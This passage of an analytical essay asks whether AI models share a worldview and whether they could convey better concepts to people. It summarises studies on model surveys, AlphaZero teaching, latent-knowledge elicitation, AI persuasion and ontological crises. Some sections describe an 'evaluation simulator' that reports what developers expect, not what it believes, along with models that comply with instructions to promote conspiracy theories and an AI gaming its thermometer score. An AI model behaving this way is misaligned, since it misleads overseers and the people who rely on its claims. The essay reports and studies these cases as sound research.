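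Short instructions also change the answers. Models told "You are a philosopher" became more likely to say that reality has a spiritual dimension, while those told that they were tax accountants favoured hierarchical authority more. A 171-word prompt about mindfulness, emptiness, the unity of all things and care for others shifted more than half of the 119 positions. For example, the models more often answered that nature is conscious.

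In another experiment, two copies of the same model exchanged 60 messages about anything they liked. The researchers then gave the model the survey with the conversation still in its context. The six models surveyed became less likely to favour mechanistic explanations and more likely to answer that nature is conscious, that all behaviour is determined, and that truth and morality are relative. Four of the seven models that held conversations usually ended up exchanging short, mystical messages about topics like silence and presence, which researchers call the "spiritual bliss" state.

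The shift in the models' answers doesn't show that they thought things over and converged, because they weren't debating the survey's questions and each talked only to a copy of itself. The opening instruction, which told them they had complete freedom to explore, also had some effect even without a conversation. If we did count the shift as the result of reflection, it would be a problem for Altair, because the models moved towards the view that truth depends on one's perspective or culture.

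Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted differently. It answered all 42 questions without a prior conversation but declined all 42 after one. Its stated reason was that it couldn't confidently take sides on such contested questions.

### The philosophers' survey

Several people have given the 2020 PhilPapers questions to AI models. *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey* covers 40 questions and five models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-R1. The prompt was "How would you answer these philosophical questions if you had opinions on them?"

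All five models rejected theism, though Claude called its position agnostic atheism, and all five answered that free will is compatible with determinism. At least four also answered that the mind is physical and that there are objective moral truths. Four answered that abstract objects such as numbers exist, a view that only 38 per cent of philosophers share.

The philosophers' results give a baseline for this agreement. Five philosophers picked at random would all think free will is compatible with determinism about 7 per cent of the time (0.59⁵), and would all reject God about 14 per cent of the time (0.67⁵). So the models do seem to agree more than philosophers would, although looking only at the questions on which the models were unanimous exaggerates the difference. They disagreed on others, such as whether time really passes. GPT-4o answered that it does, while Claude favoured the view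 that all moments exist equally.

David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University's London campus, found much the same when he gave the survey to various models. According to Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, the models often agreed with one another on questions that divide philosophers. This surprised Freeborn because companies market models such as Claude and Grok as ideologically different. The models also favoured vegetarianism or veganism more than philosophers do. Freeborn suggests that training data and system prompts may explain such views. He is cautious about calling them beliefs because models often play a role and may change their answers under pressure.

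Models look less alike on a survey of values. In *Godless hippies*, *The Economist* gave 25 models the World Values Survey, which researchers have used in about 100 countries. The survey places people on one scale from religious to secular and on another from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. Most models were on the self-expression side, but they were far apart. Whether AIs seem to share a worldview therefore depends partly on which questions we ask and whom we compare them with.

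### Models that imitate philosophers

We can also ask a model to predict how somebody else would answer. This tests what the model has learned about people, and its predictions may differ from the answers it gives for itself.

Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, gave seven models the profiles of 277 real philosophers, including their specialisms and where they had studied, and asked the models to answer the PhilPapers questions as each philosopher would. The models' answers varied less than the philosophers' own. On a scale from 0 for "reject" to 1 for "accept", the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of the philosophers' answers to each question averaged 0.062, while the models' averages ranged from 0.026 to 0.043. Llama 3.1 8B gave all the philosophers whose answers it produced the same view on whether a statue and its clay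 are two things.

The models also relied on stereotypes. In the full 2020 survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to accept an Aristotelian account of practical reason. In the models' answers, the difference averaged 69 points. When Shi and Haupt trained one model on real philosophers' answers from 2009, its answers more accurately reflected which views go together but became even less varied.

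Some of the missing variety may come from the setting Shi and Haupt used, which makes a model always give the answer it rates most likely. Suppose a model correctly estimates that each of 100 philosophers has a 67 per cent chance of rejecting God, and their profiles don't help it tell them apart. It will then answer that all 100 reject God. Each prediction is reasonable, but together they make the group look unanimous when it isn't. Sampling answers in proportion to their estimated probability would show how much of the uniformity comes from this setting.

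Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, reported a closer match. They had a model impersonate more than 500 physicists and philosophers of science and respond to 30 statements about whether science describes reality. One statement was that scientists in an advanced civilisation in another galaxy would discover many of the invisible objects our physics describes, such as electrons. On average, the imitated answers differed from the real ones by only a few per cent. But the imitated people were slightly less inclined to think that science describes reality, and their views were more coherent than real people's.

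We cannot tell from either study what worldview, if any, a model has, because the same model can imitate both a theist and an atheist.

### Similar compared with what?

In 2025 Jiang and colleagues argued that language models had become an "Artificial Hivemind". In their best-known example, they asked each of 25 models 50 times to write a metaphor about time. They reported that the responses formed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

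*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that the 2025 paper had used too easy a comparison. The 2025 paper measured similarity with a score that is close to 1 for very similar texts, and treated scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Responses to unrelated prompts typically scored about 0.11, so responses to the same prompt looked strikingly similar. But two metaphors about time will score above 0.11 even if one is about a river and the other about a thief, because both are short, figurative sentences about time.

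Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs also scored above 0.8. The original paper's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real similarity remained. In a new set of 750 responses from 15 models, 80.5 per cent compared time to a river, sometimes alongside other comparisons. The models favour this metaphor, but we can't say whether they favour it more than people do, because people weren't asked for metaphors about time.

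*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked models for single words instead of using similarity scores. It gave 105 models 96 short requests, such as "Name a tree", and repeated each one eight times. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of the answers to "Name a tree", and "serendipity" made up 46 per cent of the answers to "Pick a word".

For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models with American students who had listed examples in an earlier study. On average, the most common answer made up 69 per cent of the models' answers and 36 per cent of the students' first answers. Only 31 per cent of the students began with "oak". The comparison is rough because the students listed as many examples as they could, while the models gave only one.

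The census matters here because its requests have no single correct answer. An oak is no more a tree than a birch is, so when the models all name an oak, they can't be converging on the truth. People can also agree when there is no correct answer. Asked for a country, 66 per cent of the students named the United States, presumably because they lived there, while the models named it only twice in 820 answers. If models agree this much on requests with no correct answer, whatever causes that agreement could also cause their agreement about purpose or God.

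### Why their agreement says little about truth

Bayes' rule shows how strong the models' agreement could be as evidence. Suppose a model has a 70 per cent chance of answering that illness has no purpose if that is true, and a 40 per cent chance if it is false. One such answer multiplies the odds that illness has no purpose by 0.7 ÷ 0.4 = 1.75. Eight models giving that answer independently would multiply the odds by 1.75⁸, or about 88. Our vet, who started at four to one in favour of purpose, would end up at 22 to one against it.

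But if all eight models had learned the answer from one source, their eight answers would count as one. The odds would change by a factor of only 1.75, and the vet would still favour purpose by a little over two to one. Real models fall between these extremes. Lopez-Sola and colleagues warn that their eight models are not independent because they share training text, went through similar post-training, and in some cases descend from models that learned from other models' answers.

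Parikh's census helps separate the first two causes. Developers have released copies of some open models from each stage of training. Parikh gave the base versions a choice of about six common answers in each category, and they already preferred the most popular one in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, compared with 17 per cent by chance. This preference must come from the training text. Post-training then made the models give the popular answer much more often. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of such answers rose from 23 to 54 per cent after training on sample answers, although some of the rise came from the model learning to answer questions at all. The base version never picked "serendipity" in 199 attempts, but after this stage the model picked it 14 per cent of the time.

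Models also learn directly from other models. For example, DeepSeek trained one version of its chat model on the output of a related reasoning model. New models also learn from older ones indirectly, because the web text they train on includes more and more writing by older models. A mistaken view could spread this way until nearly every model shared it.

The shared views could still be true. Models also learned from text that 2 + 2 = 4, but we have proofs for arithmetic, so we don't have to rely on the models' agreement.

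### Do more capable models agree more?

Altair's guess is about sufficiently advanced AIs, so disagreement among today's models would count less against it if that disagreement shrank as models improved. No study has settled whether it shrinks.

In Lopez-Sola and colleagues' survey, Claude Opus 5 was the most consistent model. Two of its runs gave different answers only 5 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Flash. But a model could become more consistent without agreeing more with the others. On the shorter survey, Opus 5 differed from most of the other models because its answers were closer to people's.

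Parikh found that newer GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave more typical answers than older ones, while some of the newest Claude models gave less typical ones. When Parikh compared models of similar size, there was no clear trend across the six main families. But of 25 models that allow users to turn reasoning off, 22 gave more typical answers with their usual settings than without reasoning. This is a reason for caution, because extra thinking can increase agreement even about trees.

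*How Do AIs' Political Opinions Change As They Get Smarter And Better-Trained?*, an older Astral Codex Ten post, discusses a study of models of different sizes. It interprets one of the study's charts, which seems to be mislabeled, as showing that larger models mostly just adopt what they are trained towards faster. If that is still true, more capable models will agree more when their developers want the same things and less when they don't.

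### A test that would count

A better test would use models trained on different texts. Researchers could train one model only on European texts from before 1700, when most writers took purpose in nature for granted, and another on modern scientific texts with every discussion of God, souls and purpose removed. They would also have to post-train the two models differently, without using answers from existing chatbots, and then give both the same new measurements to explain. If the first model stopped using purpose in its explanations, or the second began to, the change would be hard to attribute to imitation.

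This would be difficult. Far less text survives from before 1700, so the first model might be too weak to learn much from the measurements. Purpose is also hard to remove from modern science, because biologists often write that the heart is for pumping blood.

The models' views would also have to stay the same when the questions are reworded. Lopez-Sola and colleagues rephrased all 18 statements in their shorter survey and got almost the same scores, with a correlation of 0.99. For the 42 worldview questions, they changed only the order of the options. A stricter test would change the options themselves, ask some questions without options, and use several languages.

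Models should change their answers in response to good arguments, though. One way to test whether they do is to have two models debate a question twice, swapping sides the second time. If the same position wins both debates, the arguments probably decided the result, but if the same model wins both, it may just be more persuasive or less likely to concede.

Researchers could measure the effect of ability by training models of several sizes in the same way and ranking them by how well they predict new observations. They could then track how much the models agree about arithmetic, purpose in nature, and how to name a tree. We would expect better models to agree more about arithmetic because each problem has one correct answer. Any increase in agreement about trees would measure the effect of habit. Agreement about purpose would be interesting only if it grew considerably faster than agreement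 about trees, and did so across the different libraries.

Finally, we would need to know whether a model relies on the concepts in its answers. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest finding a pattern inside the model that corresponds to a worldview belief and then changing it. Suppose researchers found such a pattern for purpose in nature and strengthened it. If the model then wrote more about purpose but its predictions and explanations about sick goats stayed the same, it would have the concept without relying on it.

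## Could an AI with better concepts explain them to people?

Altair expects that AIs with the correct highest-level concepts may find it hard to communicate with people about them. Suppose an AI does have these concepts. It tells the vet, who thinks illness has a purpose, that "purpose" and "cause" are both crude versions of one better concept. The conversation could fail for four reasons:

- **Words.** No human language has a word for the better concept.
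- **Grasp.** The vet can't understand the concept, whatever the AI calls it.
- **Checking.** The vet understands it but can't tell whether the AI is right to prefer it.
- **Willingness.** The vet doesn't want to give up a worldview that has worked well for decades.

### Teaching grandmasters

The best evidence about whether people can grasp an AI's concepts comes from chess. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles.

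They treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal representation and searched for new ones in four steps:

1. Before each move, AlphaZero explores many ways the game could continue. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with some that it rated lower.
2. They looked for a simple direction that separated the preferred continuation from the others at every step.
3. They kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero didn't know it but could learn it from examples. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
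4. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games accounted for it better than human games did. This removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

Each grandmaster attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
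| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king so much that White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. If the pawn hasn't moved, the same sacrifice loses. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the combination was surprising.

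People can learn a concept without having a word for it. The grandmasters learned from puzzles that the researchers hadn't labeled, and the researchers say the concepts are difficult to name without oversimplifying them.

The study is small, though, and all four players had the lessons, so we can't compare them with players who solved both sets of puzzles without teaching. The players may have improved partly because they realised that the answers were likely to be strange. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the new puzzles but played a different move. They may have understood the concept without being ready to rely on it.

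It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond chess. The researchers had already discarded nearly all the candidate concepts, partly to make sure the rest were teachable. The grandmasters also knew thousands of related patterns, while someone learning a new highest-level concept might have much less to build on. And no teaching method will work for concepts that people can never understand, if there are any.

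### New words for machine concepts

People can learn a concept without a word for it, but a word makes it much easier to use. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining new words for machine concepts. Without the word "house", we would have to describe a house every time we wanted to mention one, and we could hardly form words like "houseboat". A new word also reminds us that the machine's concept may differ from ours. For example, if we find a part of a network that responds to happy and unhappy sentences and call it "sentiment", we may assume that it tracks exactly what we mean by sentiment.

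Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen once machines can do things that people don't know how to do, rather than close by itself as models improve. This could happen, but better performance doesn't always require new concepts. As Schut and colleagues acknowledge, a machine can also outperform people by computing more.

They also warn that someone can name a concept without understanding it, and say that a good new word refers to something just beyond what the learner already knows. With a word for the concept that replaces "purpose" and "cause", the vet could ask about it but might not understand the answers.

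Researchers can teach a language model a new word by adding it to the model's vocabulary and adjusting only the numbers that represent that word, using examples of the behaviour it should produce. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues did this with seven simple concepts, such as short answers, flattery and wrong answers, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). In Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, the new words produced on average 92 per cent of the change in behaviour that the training examples called for.

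The researchers then asked Gemma what each new word meant, had a larger model summarise its answers, and replaced the word with the summary. The summaries still produced 83 per cent of the change on average, so Gemma's accounts of the words were mostly useful.

But in one experiment, after researchers trained a word to mean a single-sentence answer, Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym. When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Both models treat "lack" as something like "brief", a meaning English speakers wouldn't guess. So two AIs could agree on what an explanation means while people misunderstand it.

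These tests measured how models behaved, not whether people learned anything. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests testing people by asking them to predict which new examples the machine's concept applies to. If the vet could sort unfamiliar cases as the AI does, that would be good evidence that the vet had grasped the concept.

### Translation can be easier in one direction

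Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents allows one mind's concept to determine another's but not the other way around. Suppose an AI sorts events into four kinds, A, B, C and D, and people call A and B "deliberate" and C and D "accidental". The AI can always work out which word people would use, but people who know only that an event was deliberate can't tell whether it was A or B.

In chess, an AI picked up human concepts more easily than people picked up the AI's. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many human chess concepts correspond closely to AlphaZero's internal representations, although nobody had taught it those concepts. The grandmasters needed examples to learn AlphaZero's concepts.

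An AI with better concepts might be able to talk to us using our concepts long before we could use its own. That would be enough for many purposes, just as a doctor can tell a patient to rest without explaining immunology.

Explaining works less well if our concept doesn't correspond to anything. Suppose illness has no purpose and a vet asks the AI what a goat's illness is for. The AI can't work out a purpose from its own picture of the world, because the illness has none. But it can predict what answer the vet would accept, and the vet may not be able to tell that the AI is doing this.

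### Why rewarding good answers doesn't guarantee honesty

In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train an AI to report honestly what it believes, even about things its developers can't observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that one large class of training methods can't guarantee that an AI will do this.

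They define an honest answer as the one the AI considers most probable given what it has observed, and a truthful answer as one that is true. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken signal gives an honest decision that isn't truthful. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable and well-informed AI is honest exactly when it is truthful. This seems to mean that developers could train an AI to be honest by rewarding true answers.

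The difficulty is that developers can only reward answers that they think are true. In the paper's main example, an AI and its developers see the same reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and the AI answers questions about the weather. Neither can observe whether the sun was shining, but both can guess from the measurements.

Suppose the developers assume that warm, dry days are sunny, and this is true of every day in the training data. Later, wildfire smoke hides the sun on a warm, dry day. The AI recognises the smoke's effect on the measurements, but the developers don't.

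| Day | Was it sunny? | Developers' guess | Honest AI | AI that predicts the developers' guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and dry (training) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cold and wet (training) | No | No | No | No |
| Warm, dry and smoky (later) | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Friedl and colleagues call the AI in the last column an evaluation simulator. The argument for their impossibility theorem is short:

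1. The developers reward answers that match their own best guess.
2. Their guess is always right during training, so the honest AI and the evaluation simulator both earn the highest possible reward.
3. There is some other situation in which the developers would guess wrong, and there the two AIs give different answers.
4. A training method that has no preference between equally capable AIs can't separate these two, so it may produce either.

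More training days of the same sort wouldn't help, because both AIs would get those right as well. The problem is worse if the developers make mistakes during training that follow a pattern an AI can learn. An honest AI would then lose reward whenever the developers were wrong, so every AI that earns as much reward as possible would be an evaluation simulator.

The impossibility theorem shows that honesty isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't show that dishonesty is likely. Real training methods may favour honest AIs or dishonest ones, and nobody knows which. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that examine an AI's internal representations as well as its answers.

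People's mistakes about worldviews are likely to follow patterns. If most of the people who rate an AI's answers think illness has a purpose and mark down answers that deny it, the AI will get higher ratings by agreeing with them. The AI would then describe to the vet a familiar worldview that it didn't rely on.

However, the theorems assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables. They may disagree about whether it was sunny, but both have the concept of sunshine. Friedl and colleagues leave mismatched concepts for later work, and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about something that corresponds to nothing in your model of the world. If someone asks where a dead relative's soul is and the AI's model contains no souls, it can't honestly name a place. It could honestly say that there are no souls, but it will only learn to do so if its developers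 allow that answer and don't penalise it. Getting honest answers therefore seems harder when the AI and its developers have different concepts.

### Accepting what we don't understand

In mathematics, people can accept an AI's conclusion without understanding its reasoning or trusting its honesty. They can run its proof through a proof checker, a program that confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the proof passes, mathematicians can accept the theorem, even if the proof uses concepts that nobody has learned yet. They do need to understand the theorem's statement, because the checker can't confirm that the statement expresses what they meant.

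Other subjects have weaker checks. A chess player who doubts AlphaZero's plan can play it out and see who wins. Biologists can compare a predicted protein shape with measurements. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) gives AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as an example of a system whose discoveries haven't become human intuitions, though scientists still use its predictions.

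We can't check a proof that purpose is not part of reality, because people don't agree on the rules that such a proof would have to follow. If the AI's new concept helped it predict which goats would recover, the vet could at least test those predictions. But the AI and the vet may predict the same recoveries.

### Changing people's minds

Even a correct and well-explained worldview may not convince people who would have to give up a lot to accept it. Researchers have tested whether AIs can change people's opinions about policies and conspiracy theories, but they have not settled how well AIs can change worldviews.

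*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AIs with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. Some of the persuaders were elite debaters, including four world champions, who had prepared and could win cash prizes. In text conversations about British policy issues, the AIs still changed people's agreement by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, on a scale from 0 to 100.

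The AIs' main advantage was probably the amount of information they could supply. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but this fell to about 12 when the researchers limited them to human speed and message length. With those limits, the AIs were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) had similarly found that telling models to use information increased both the number of claims they made and their persuasiveness, with larger effects for newer models than for an older one.

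The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. Across the groups that Hackenburg and colleagues compared, the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less so, but listeners could hardly tell. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated with whether people felt their partner had made things up.

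The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 at a follow-up five to ten months later. A single conversation about policy is therefore unlikely to change someone's opinion permanently, and a worldview that supports many other beliefs may be even harder to change.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether truth has an advantage. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. Nearly all the theories were false. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

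| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the model was about equally persuasive in both directions, though large changes in belief were somewhat more common toward the truth. With the safeguards removed, 16 per cent of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard arguments for it.

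Telling the model to be accurate removed most of the effect of arguing for a theory, partly because the model sometimes ended up arguing against it. The remaining effect is a reason to be cautious about explanations from AIs, because a model can mislead people by choosing true statements selectively, and checking each sentence wouldn't reveal the problem.

Models also differed in how often they followed instructions to mislead. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to argue for the theories, it mostly refused or argued against them, and belief in the theories fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied.

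People were also willing to reconsider theories they had put forward themselves. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), participants described their own theories about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the killing of Charlie Kirk. Talking with an AI that argued against the theory lowered belief in it by about 7 points compared with talking about something else. But in the Trump case, it didn't make people trust the official explanation more. An AI might similarly weaken the vet's belief in purpose without convincing the vet of anything else.

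Religious people in Costello and colleagues' experiments were not clearly easier or harder to persuade than others. That doesn't tell us how they would respond to an AI that argued against their religion, because someone can give up a theory about an assassination without losing friends, comfort or a reason to live as they do.

### When should we take an AI's word for it?

Explaining and persuading can each happen without the other. The vet might learn to apply the AI's concept perfectly and still think that illness has a purpose, just as an atheist can understand the concept of a soul without believing in one. Or the vet might stop thinking illness has a purpose after hearing 37 impressive claims, without understanding anything new.

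*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a language model's explanation can be persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its conclusion. It therefore recommends judging an explanation by what it enables people to do, such as solve problems or predict observations that they couldn't before. The grandmasters took a test like this when they solved new puzzles without AlphaZero's help. The persuasion experiments, by contrast, mainly measured how much people agreed.

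If an AI can't explain its worldview, the vet could still defer to it, just as people often reasonably defer to experts they don't understand. Suppose the AI has diagnosed 1,000 sick goats, and later tests confirmed 990 of the diagnoses. The vet has good reason to accept the next diagnosis even if no one understands the AI's reasoning.

That record is much weaker evidence about purpose, because no test has confirmed or refuted the AI's answers to such questions. Its skill with goats shows that it reasons well about some things, but its opinion about purpose could still come from the books it learned from or from what its trainers liked to hear.

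Being convinced by the AI isn't much evidence either if the AI could have convinced the vet of the opposite. If the AI is equally likely to persuade the vet that illness has no purpose whether or not that is true, its success shouldn't change how confident the vet is in the claim. The AI's arguments may be good, but the vet has to judge them on their merits.

The vet would have a better reason to defer if AIs trained on very different texts reached the same conclusion and relied on it. It would also help if the AIs failed to persuade people when told to argue the other side. Until then, it seems reasonable for the vet to take the AI's view seriously and become somewhat less confident, but not to adopt a new worldview on its authority.

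Deference also has limits. The vet could accept that the AI's concept is better, start using its word, and let the AI decide when the word applies, much as most people let chemists decide what counts as water. On some philosophers' view, that might be enough for the vet to share the concept. But the vet would have to ask the AI about every new case, and would probably still think about goats in terms of purpose.

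## What happens to values stated in mistaken concepts?

Suppose Ruth wants above all to save souls. She thinks that everyone has a soul that goes to heaven or hell when they die, and that people who convert to her religion go to heaven. She asks an AI to help, but the AI thinks there are no souls. Altair expects this kind of ontological crisis if people's values depend on mistaken highest-level concepts.

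*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes the problem for an AI with a utility function, which scores every state in the AI's model of the world. If the AI replaces its model, the old scores may no longer apply to anything. For example, developers might want an AI to keep a room warm, and define warmth by the movement of atoms. If the AI then adopts quantum physics, where atoms aren't clearly defined objects, it can no longer use that definition to score the room.

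Developers could avoid the problem by scoring the AI on its sensor readings, which don't depend on what it thinks the world is made of. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because developers care about the world itself. An AI scored only on how high a thermometer reads could hold a match under the thermometer and leave the room cold.

### A corridor that is longer than expected

In de Blanc's worked example, an agent is in a corridor that it thinks has four cells. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to be at the right end, so cell 4 scores 1 and the other cells score 0. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

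Most people would say that the robot should now go to cell 5. De Blanc's method gets the same answer by comparing how the two models behave:

1. Match each cell in the new model with one or more cells in the old model, using probabilities if the match is uncertain. Make a second set of matches from the old model to the new one.
2. Pick a new cell and an action, such as moving left. Translate the cell into the old model, use the old model to predict the result, and translate the result back.
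3. Compare this with the new model's own prediction. Do the same for every cell and action, and then in the opposite direction. Also compare what the robot would see in matching cells.
4. Adjust both sets of matches to make the total error as small as possible.
5. Give each new cell the average score of the old cells that it matches, weighted by probability.

The table shows the matches that de Blanc's program found. The last column is for standing in old cell 2, a goal that de Blanc doesn't consider.

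| New cell | Matching old cell | Score if the goal was old cell 4 | Score if the goal was old cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With the second goal, the robot would go to new cell 2. Whether this is right depends on why its developers chose old cell 2, which was one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. If they chose it because there is a power socket near the left end, new cell 2 is correct. If they chose it because a heater at the right end is comfortable from two steps away, the robot should go to new cell 3. The old scores don't record the reason, so comparing the two models can't recover it.

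De Blanc's program also found different matches from different random starting points because the search has several local optima. The table shows the best matches from ten runs. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

For Ruth, the main difficulty is that the method has to match every new state with something in the old model, even when the thing she values has no counterpart. Suppose her model has two permanent states after death, heaven and hell, and the AI's model has only one, dead. Nobody alive can observe any difference between them. Let p be the probability with which the AI matches "dead" with heaven. If we translate someone in heaven into the AI's model and back, they are still in heaven with probability p. Someone in hell is still in hell with probability 1 − p. By de Blanc's measure, the total error is proportional to

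−log₂ p − log₂(1 − p).

This is lowest when p is 0.5, where it equals 2, and it rises to about 3.5 when p is 0.9 or 0.1. If heaven scores 1 and hell scores −1, every dead person therefore scores 0, whether or not Ruth converted them. The AI has found the best translation by the method's standard, but that translation gives it no reason to help her convert anyone.

### The self and the will

People's values may already depend on concepts that don't fit the world very well. In Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), a robot collects spare change around its owner's house, using a model of the world that contains everyday objects and pets. A prankster replaces that model with one of particle physics, and the robot crashes because the new model contains no coins.

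Dai points out that our everyday model of the world contains a self, other people and lifeless matter, and that our values seem to depend on these divisions. Someone can be selfish simply by treating one person in the model differently from everyone else. But a description in terms of physics has no label for the self and no amount of pain for each person. We cope by keeping the everyday model and using physics only for particular problems, such as building a bridge, so we never have to decide which patterns of particles are pain.

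Dai doubts that this would keep working if people could make vast numbers of copies of themselves. If Ruth had a thousand copies, she couldn't use her everyday concept of a self to decide which of them to be selfish about.

Free will raises a similar problem. One commenter on Dai's post suggests that many people's sense of morality assumes a will that is not part of the physical world. When they see evidence that people are physical systems, some reject the evidence and others change their concept of free will to fit it. Those who change the concept can still hold people responsible for what they do.

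LessWrong's wiki entry *Ontological crisis* gives loss of faith in God as a clear human example. Dai thinks it is at most a mild crisis, because a world of selves, other people and matter isn't very different from the same world with gods added. That seems right for someone whose religion is one concern among many, but removing souls from Ruth's picture of the world removes what she cares about most.

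Dai also thinks people dismiss nihilism too quickly. Evolution put our everyday model together haphazardly, so there may be no principled way to translate the values that depend on it, and we may have to conclude that nothing in the new model matters.

### Rescuing a value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where de Blanc worked, argues in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* against giving up a value so easily when the concept behind it turns out to be mistaken. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered movement of particles. They could decide that warmth doesn't exist and stop caring about it, or decide that it is made of moving particles and go on valuing it. Yudkowsky recommends the second response. He thinks that if X turns out to be made of Y, we should by default feel about Y as we felt about X.

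Yudkowsky accepts that someone who has completely stopped caring about warmth is as consistent as someone who values moving particles. The argument is meant for people who haven't decided yet and who may find it unreasonable to end up caring about nothing.

Souls are a harder case than heat because heat is real but made of something else, while the AI thinks souls don't exist. As another commenter on Dai's post points out, something that isn't fundamental is much easier to deal with than something that isn't real.

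Yudkowsky's example of something unreal is caloric, the fluid that many scientists once identified with heat. If people had come to value caloric itself and then learned it didn't exist, it would make sense for them to go back to their earlier feelings about warmth and attach those to moving particles. It would be silly to value the closest thing to caloric instead, perhaps electricity. Similarly, someone who defined goodness as whatever God wants and then stopped believing in God could return to the moral feelings they had before adopting that definition.

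Ruth could try to go back to what she cared about before she learned about souls, perhaps the safety of the people she loved. But it is hard to know how far back she should go. Yudkowsky notes that Christian theology seems to have played an important part in building opposition to slavery, and that we may have arrived at equal rights partly through the belief that God created all souls equal. If we discarded every value that people reached through a belief in souls, we might discard equal rights too.

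### Mistaken concepts or mistaken values?

Someone who runs into a burning house to save a child and finds it empty was wrong to think a child was inside, but not wrong to care about the child. Ruth may be in the same position. If there are no souls, she can't save any, but she wasn't wrong to want people to be happy forever instead of suffering forever.

Someone can also have accurate concepts and terrible values. A torturer may understand pain very well. So even if AIs arrived at the correct highest-level concepts, that alone wouldn't show their values were better than Ruth's.

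The two kinds of mistake are harder to separate when a concept is someone's reason for valuing something. Suppose Ruth thinks that cruelty to dogs doesn't matter because dogs have no souls. If nobody has a soul, her reasoning implies that cruelty to people doesn't matter either. She won't accept that, so she needs another reason why people matter. If that reason is that people can suffer, it applies to dogs too. Losing the concept of a soul then gives her a reason to change her values, but only because she was already sure that people matter.

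The correct highest-level concepts might also include an objective concept of value. An AI that had them might then know something about what Ruth ought to want. But it would have to be right about value, and being right about souls is weak evidence of that.

### People who leave a religion

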